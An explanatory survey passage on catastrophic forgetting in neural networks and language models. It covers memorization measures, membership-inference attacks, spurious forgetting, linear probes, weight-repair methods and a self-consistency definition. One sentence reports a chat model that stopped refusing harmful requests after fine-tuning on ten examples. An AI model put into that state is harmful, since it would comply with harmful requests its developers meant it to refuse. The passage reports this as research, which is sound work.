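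Similarity between the new task and the old document barely predicted forgetting. In OLMo-1B, neither shared words nor similar representations had a correlation above 0.05 with forgetting. The dot product of the gradients reached only 0.06, even though it determines the effect of a single small step. The gradients change over the many steps of fine-tuning, which may be why the dot product is a poor predictor over a whole run.

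In most of Jin and Ren's tests, replay that prioritized the pretraining documents predicted to be forgotten reduced forgetting on other pretraining documents by a statistically significant amount. On a set of standard benchmarks, it was only slightly better than random replay, and the difference was not significant.

### Memorized text

A language model can also lose the wording of a passage while keeping its general abilities. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, studied this in models with 125 million to 13 billion weights. They count a token of the training text as memorized if the model ranks it as the most likely one in its context. As training continued on other text, the share of memorized tokens in the earlier passages fell and then levelled off. This lower limit, which the researchers call the forgetting baseline, was higher in larger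 models.

Wei and colleagues object that this measure is really accuracy. A model that was never trained on a passage can still predict many of its words correctly, and a larger model can predict more. Part of the forgetting baseline may therefore reflect general skill at predicting text rather than memory of the passage.

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) test whether an attacker can still tell that an example was in the training data. They count the example as forgotten if, a given number of steps after the model last trained on it, a given attack succeeds no more often than a chosen limit. This measure can differ from accuracy, because a model may get an example wrong while retaining detectable traces of it, or get it right through general skill when no trace is left.

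One way to measure forgetting is to train two copies of a model, one of which is also trained on a small set of unusual examples. Both copies then continue training on the ordinary data, and an attack is used to identify which copy was trained on the extra examples. In one test, an image network halfway through its training on ImageNet was trained on a batch containing these examples ten times. The attack was almost always right at first. After ten more epochs, or about 50,000 gradient steps, its precision had fallen to roughly 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the network had forgotten most of the detail but not all of it.

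For language models, they inserted sequences of random tokens, which no amount of general skill would help a model predict. Their measure, exposure, compares the loss on the inserted sequence with the loss on all the other sequences that they might have inserted:

exposure = log₂(number of possible sequences) − log₂(rank of the inserted one)

With 1,024 possible sequences, exposure is 10 if the inserted one has the lowest loss and 1 if it has the 512th lowest. A model with 110 million weights gradually forgot the sequences, whether it had seen them once or 100 times.

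Jagielski and colleagues suggest that the forgetting depends on randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. They found that models trained without any randomness did not forget. In that case the same data always produce the same weights, so a well-informed attacker could detect even a slight effect of one example. In very large training runs, examples seen early may thus gain some privacy while those seen later lose some, but this privacy isn't guaranteed, because a stronger attack might still find traces of the early examples.

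## Is the forgotten knowledge gone, or only out of reach?

When a network's right answer becomes wrong, the network may have lost the underlying knowledge, or it may still have it but fail to use it. Accuracy, the share lost (F) and retention can't distinguish these cases because they are based only on the network's answers. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure has this limit, since a lost answer "need not imply" that the model has lost the underlying information. The savings test of 1989 was an early attempt to detect knowledge that a network's answers don't show, and researchers have since added several others.

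### Right answers in the wrong form

A model can retain an answer but output it in a form that the scoring program doesn't accept. For example, when Harmon and colleagues' coding models were asked in a chat format who was president of the US, they could follow their reply with code that often contained more answers, which made it hard to tell which answer to score. These models had become worse at following instructions, but their wrong scores are not evidence that they had forgotten the presidents.

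Zhang and Fan measured this kind of drift directly. For each multiple-choice question, they added the probabilities that the model gave to the four answer letters as its next token. The total averaged 100% in the original model and between 85.1% and 90.8% in the versions they fine-tuned in a chain, mostly on short passages of textbook prose. If the lowest-scoring version sampled its first token from these probabilities, about 15% of its replies would not start with one of the four letters.

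However, Zhang and Fan calculated accuracy by comparing the four letters only with one another, so a reply in the wrong form couldn't lower the score. Accuracy still fell by 2.4 to 3.75 percentage points in six of the seven chained versions. The losses were uneven, and in the worst version, accuracy on computer networks fell from 76.6% to 64.3%, more than three times the overall drop. Something other than answer format must explain these losses, which could be missing knowledge, a new preference for certain letters, or both.

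### A different prompt

Changing the prompt can bring back abilities that a model seems to have lost, as Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan reported in 2024 in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary, the paper found that fine-tuning skews the model's implicit inference about which task to perform but does not erase the ability itself. For example, a model fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative might reply "positive" when asked to summarise one. If a differently worded request produces a good summary, the model can still summarise.

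If a new prompt restores the ability, the weights still hold it, provided that the prompt didn't supply it. Worked examples in a prompt can teach a model a simple task, so recovery with them is weaker evidence than recovery with a plain rewording. The original model should also be tested with the new prompt, because a better prompt may raise its score just as much and leave the gap between the two versions unchanged. Failure is harder to interpret, since another prompt might work.

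### A new readout

The last layer of an image network turns the previous layer's activations into a score for each class. If later training only shuffled the order of those activations, the last layer would no longer match them and accuracy would collapse, even though the network had lost no information about the images. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* to argue for a test called a linear probe. After the network has learned the later tasks, they freeze it, train a new last layer on the old task's images, and measure accuracy on that task's test images.

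They trained networks on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes each, without replay or any other protection. The table shows accuracy on the first task, where guessing would score 10%.

| Network | Right after the first task | After all ten tasks | After all ten, with a new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.2% | 20.8% | 64.8% |
| ResNet-18, four times as wide | 83.3% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
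| ResNet with 101 layers | 82.9% | 19.8% | 67.9% |

Most of the apparent loss disappeared with a new readout. The larger networks forgot no less than the smaller one when measured by ordinary accuracy, but they retained more when measured by this probe.

To measure fairly what the representation lost, researchers have to run the probe both before and after the later training. Davari and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 split into two tasks. After training on the second task, the network's accuracy on the first fell from about 85% to 63.6%, while the probe's accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. In the layers nearest the input, the probe did slightly better after the second task than before it.

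The new readout trains on the old task, so it may learn the task again from features that any image network would have. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a probe on the first block of layers alone reached 64%. In another experiment, each network trained on the data only once. A ResNet-18 scored 18.6% on the first task right after training on it, and after nine more tasks, a new readout on the same network scored 39.8%. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much of the task the network has retained. A probe on a network that had never trained on the first task would be a helpful control.

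Still, a readout is easy to replace. Davari and colleagues also trained a network with a loss that encourages similar activations for images of the same class. At the end, they averaged the network's activations over five stored images per class and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. This gave 48% accuracy on the first task without training the network further.

### Relearning half of the facts

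*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduces a relearning test that a model can't pass by general skill. A new readout can learn to tell frogs from trucks, but this test is harder to pass because practice on other people's birthdays can't teach a model one particular person's.

Researchers invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work. They trained a small language model on statements about 100,000 of them, then on questions and answers about the same people. Next they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

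To find out what was left, they took copies of the model saved throughout this training, retrained each for one epoch on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on questions about the other half. The retraining included no facts about the people in the test. A copy saved when accuracy had collapsed to its lowest point still answered almost all of the test questions correctly, and a copy saved at the end of training on the new people answered 96% correctly. The collapse was scored on only the first token of each answer, while the recovery was scored on an exact match of the whole answer. The second rule is stricter, so lenient scoring can't explain the recovery.

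Zheng and colleagues call such a drop spurious forgetting. In their account, the model keeps the knowledge but loses its "task alignment", the ability to apply it to a particular kind of task. They also describe a chat model that stopped refusing harmful requests after training on ten examples and started refusing again after training on ten refusals. This second case is weaker evidence of retained knowledge, because refusing is a single general habit that ten examples might teach afresh, unlike 50,000 separate birthdays.

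Hidden knowledge was still of little practical use, because without retraining the model ended with 11% accuracy on the old questions. Freezing the layers nearest the input during the new training raised this to at most 44%, and keeping a fifth of the old data for replay raised it to 77%.

### Facts that return without practice

Zheng's team needed old questions to bring the answers back. But Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that old facts can partly return while a model trains only on new ones.

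They also used invented people, but split the possible answers to each question into two halves. They first trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on facts about 4,000 people. The answers for 2,000 of them (group A) all came from the first half, and the answers for the other 2,000 (group B) all came from the second. They then trained it on 500 new people with answers from the second half. Its recall of group A collapsed before it had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then declined slowly. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly without collapsing.

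Palit and colleagues attribute the collapse to a shift that affects all the old facts alike. Because questions about hometowns resemble one another, the model first learns from the new people to favour second-half cities, whoever the question is about. Suppose the right answer for someone in group A is Boston, which the model gives a score of 6, while the best other first-half city scores 4 and the best second-half city scores 3. If training adds 4 to every second-half city, the best of them now scores 7 and beats Boston. The model's answer is now wrong, but Boston still outscores every other first-half city.

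The recovery depends on normalization, which rescales the network's activations to a fixed overall size. As the shared shift grows, the part of the activations that distinguishes one person from another has to shrink. Telling the new people apart eventually requires that part, so further training removes the shift. To test this account, Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in scores across the old facts about each attribute, such as hometown. This eliminated the collapse and left only the slow decline.

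Palit and colleagues then tracked 422 facts that OLMo 2 1B, a released model with about one billion weights, already knew. They trained it on facts about invented people in one experiment and about real products and their manufacturers in another. Recall of the old facts dropped in both experiments but recovered only in the one with invented people. They suggest that the kind of product hints at the manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful and training never reversed it. However, the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways, and the researchers studied only one released model.

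Most of the old facts had survived, even where they did not return. Palit and colleagues took the change that training had made to each weight matrix, found the rank-1 matrix closest to that change, and subtracted it from the trained weights. This restored most of the missing facts in both experiments, though the model did somewhat worse on the new ones. Subtracting a random rank-1 matrix of the same size had no effect.

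### Repairing a damaged model

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, do almost the reverse. They split each table of weight changes into rank-1 pieces, keep the largest and discard the many small ones, which they regard as noise from training. In their most extreme case, fine-tuning a four-billion-weight Qwen model on medical questions cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair recovered 87.6% of that loss, which would bring its accuracy back to about 82%. Across 30 cases where fine-tuning had lowered a benchmark score by at least three percentage points, the repair recovered an average of 80.9% of the loss.

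Removing the largest part of a change to the weights and removing its smallest parts can both restore old abilities, because both edits move the weights some of the way back to the original model. Moving them all the way back would restore every old ability, regardless of what the fine-tuned model had kept. In Abro and Tahir's comparison, averaging the weights with the original ones reversed 76.3% of the damage. Their repair was better mainly because it preserved more of what fine-tuning had improved. Its success shows that someone with the original weights can reverse the damage, but not that the fine-tuned model still contained the ability. Palit's edit also needs the original weights, but it is better evidence that the ability remained, because it puts back only one piece of each table and has a random control.

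*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small network that corrects the model's final activations. A second network, trained on repairs of other models, generates this attachment. Going by the published scores, six models retained about 82% of the original models' average on 15 general benchmarks after fine-tuning. The repair raised this to 93.4%, and the models kept 99.5% of their performance in their specialised fields.

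Some of that gain must be new learning. The system trained on labelled examples of general tasks, and on one benchmark a repaired model scored 65.4%, compared with 51.4% for the original and 53.8% for the fine-tuned version. The 93.4% therefore includes both recovered and new abilities, in unknown proportions.

### Forgetting as inconsistency

All these tests ask about particular facts or tasks. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, instead define forgetting as a property of the way a learner updates itself. Their idea is that data a learner has generated from its own predictions can't tell it anything new, so training on such data should leave those predictions unchanged on average. The test has five steps:

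1. Record the learner's current predictions about future data.
2. Draw an answer at random from those predictions and treat it as real. Any inputs that the learner doesn't generate itself, such as images, come from an outside source.
3. Update the learner on that answer in its usual way. Carry out steps 2 and 3 a total of k times.
4. Average the resulting predictions over all the answers that it might have drawn.
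5. Compare this average with the predictions from step 1.

If the two match, the learner is self-consistent over k steps, and Sanati and colleagues count it as not forgetting. If they differ, the learner's propensity to forget is the size of the difference, which can be measured, for example, by KL divergence.

A coin makes a small example (ours, not theirs). Two learners estimate the chance of heads as (heads seen + 1) ÷ (tosses seen + 2). Both have seen two heads, so both predict 75%. From now on, the first learner keeps all its tosses, while the second discards its earlier tosses whenever a new one arrives. We let each imagine one toss, which comes up heads with a probability of 75%, and learn from it:

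| Learner | Prediction after imagined heads | After imagined tails | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every toss | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Keeps only the latest toss | 66.7% | 33.3% | 58.3% |

The first learner changes its prediction after either result, but the changes cancel out. The second learner's prediction drifts from 75% to 58.3% without any new evidence, because it has discarded the two heads. The full definition compares predictions about the whole sequence of future data, not just the next toss.

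Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence. Sanati and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that learners that follow it exactly never forget in this sense, even if their model of the world is wrong. So a change in a learner's parameters isn't forgetting in itself. Networks trained by gradient descent did forget in every setting the researchers tried, including ordinary training on unchanging data. In a small classification experiment, the propensity to forget rose sharply when the task changed. The researchers also found that networks trained most efficiently with a moderate amount of forgetting.

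The definition deliberately excludes changes that never affect behaviour. If a learner stores an old example for replay but never uses it, deleting that example doesn't count as forgetting because no prediction changes. But a shift in probabilities can count even when every top answer stays the same.

Spurious forgetting is harder to classify. If another prompt would elicit a fact, that fact is still part of the model's predictions, as long as the comparison includes such prompts. A fact that returns only after more training is not part of them, because the definition holds the learner's predictions fixed when projecting into the future. However, Sanati and colleagues do count stored examples that later training will use, since those eventually influence behaviour, and one could argue that Zheng's hidden birthdays should count too.

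### What is really lost?

No test can prove that knowledge is gone, because each test rules out only one way of reaching it. But some losses have persisted despite good attempts at recovery. Zheng's model failed on 4% of the old answers after retraining, although it had recovered almost all of them earlier. In Palit's experiments, the slow decline continued after the shared shift was removed, because training had also moved each old fact separately towards the answers of the new facts that resembled it. Removing the shift barely helped Group B, whose losses came mainly from this second process. Jagielski and colleagues' attacks, which needed only a detectable trace of an example, also lost most of their power as training continued.

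There is good evidence that sudden, early collapses in factual recall can be mostly a loss of access to the knowledge, and that gradual declines more often mean the knowledge is gone. But most of this evidence comes from small models that had perfectly learned invented facts, and nobody has yet measured how much of a typical released model's forgetting is of each kind.

How much this distinction matters depends on who is asking. A user needs the behavioural definition, measured with realistic prompts, because an answer that only retraining could recover doesn't help them. A developer choosing a remedy also needs the tests of access, because a little replay may restore a hidden ability, while an erased one has to be taught again. Self-consistency suits a researcher comparing learning rules, but a developer can't use it to find which answers an update broke. A company that has promised to delete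 someone's data must meet the strictest standard, because a detail such as that person's birthday isn't deleted if a short round of training on other people's records would bring it back.
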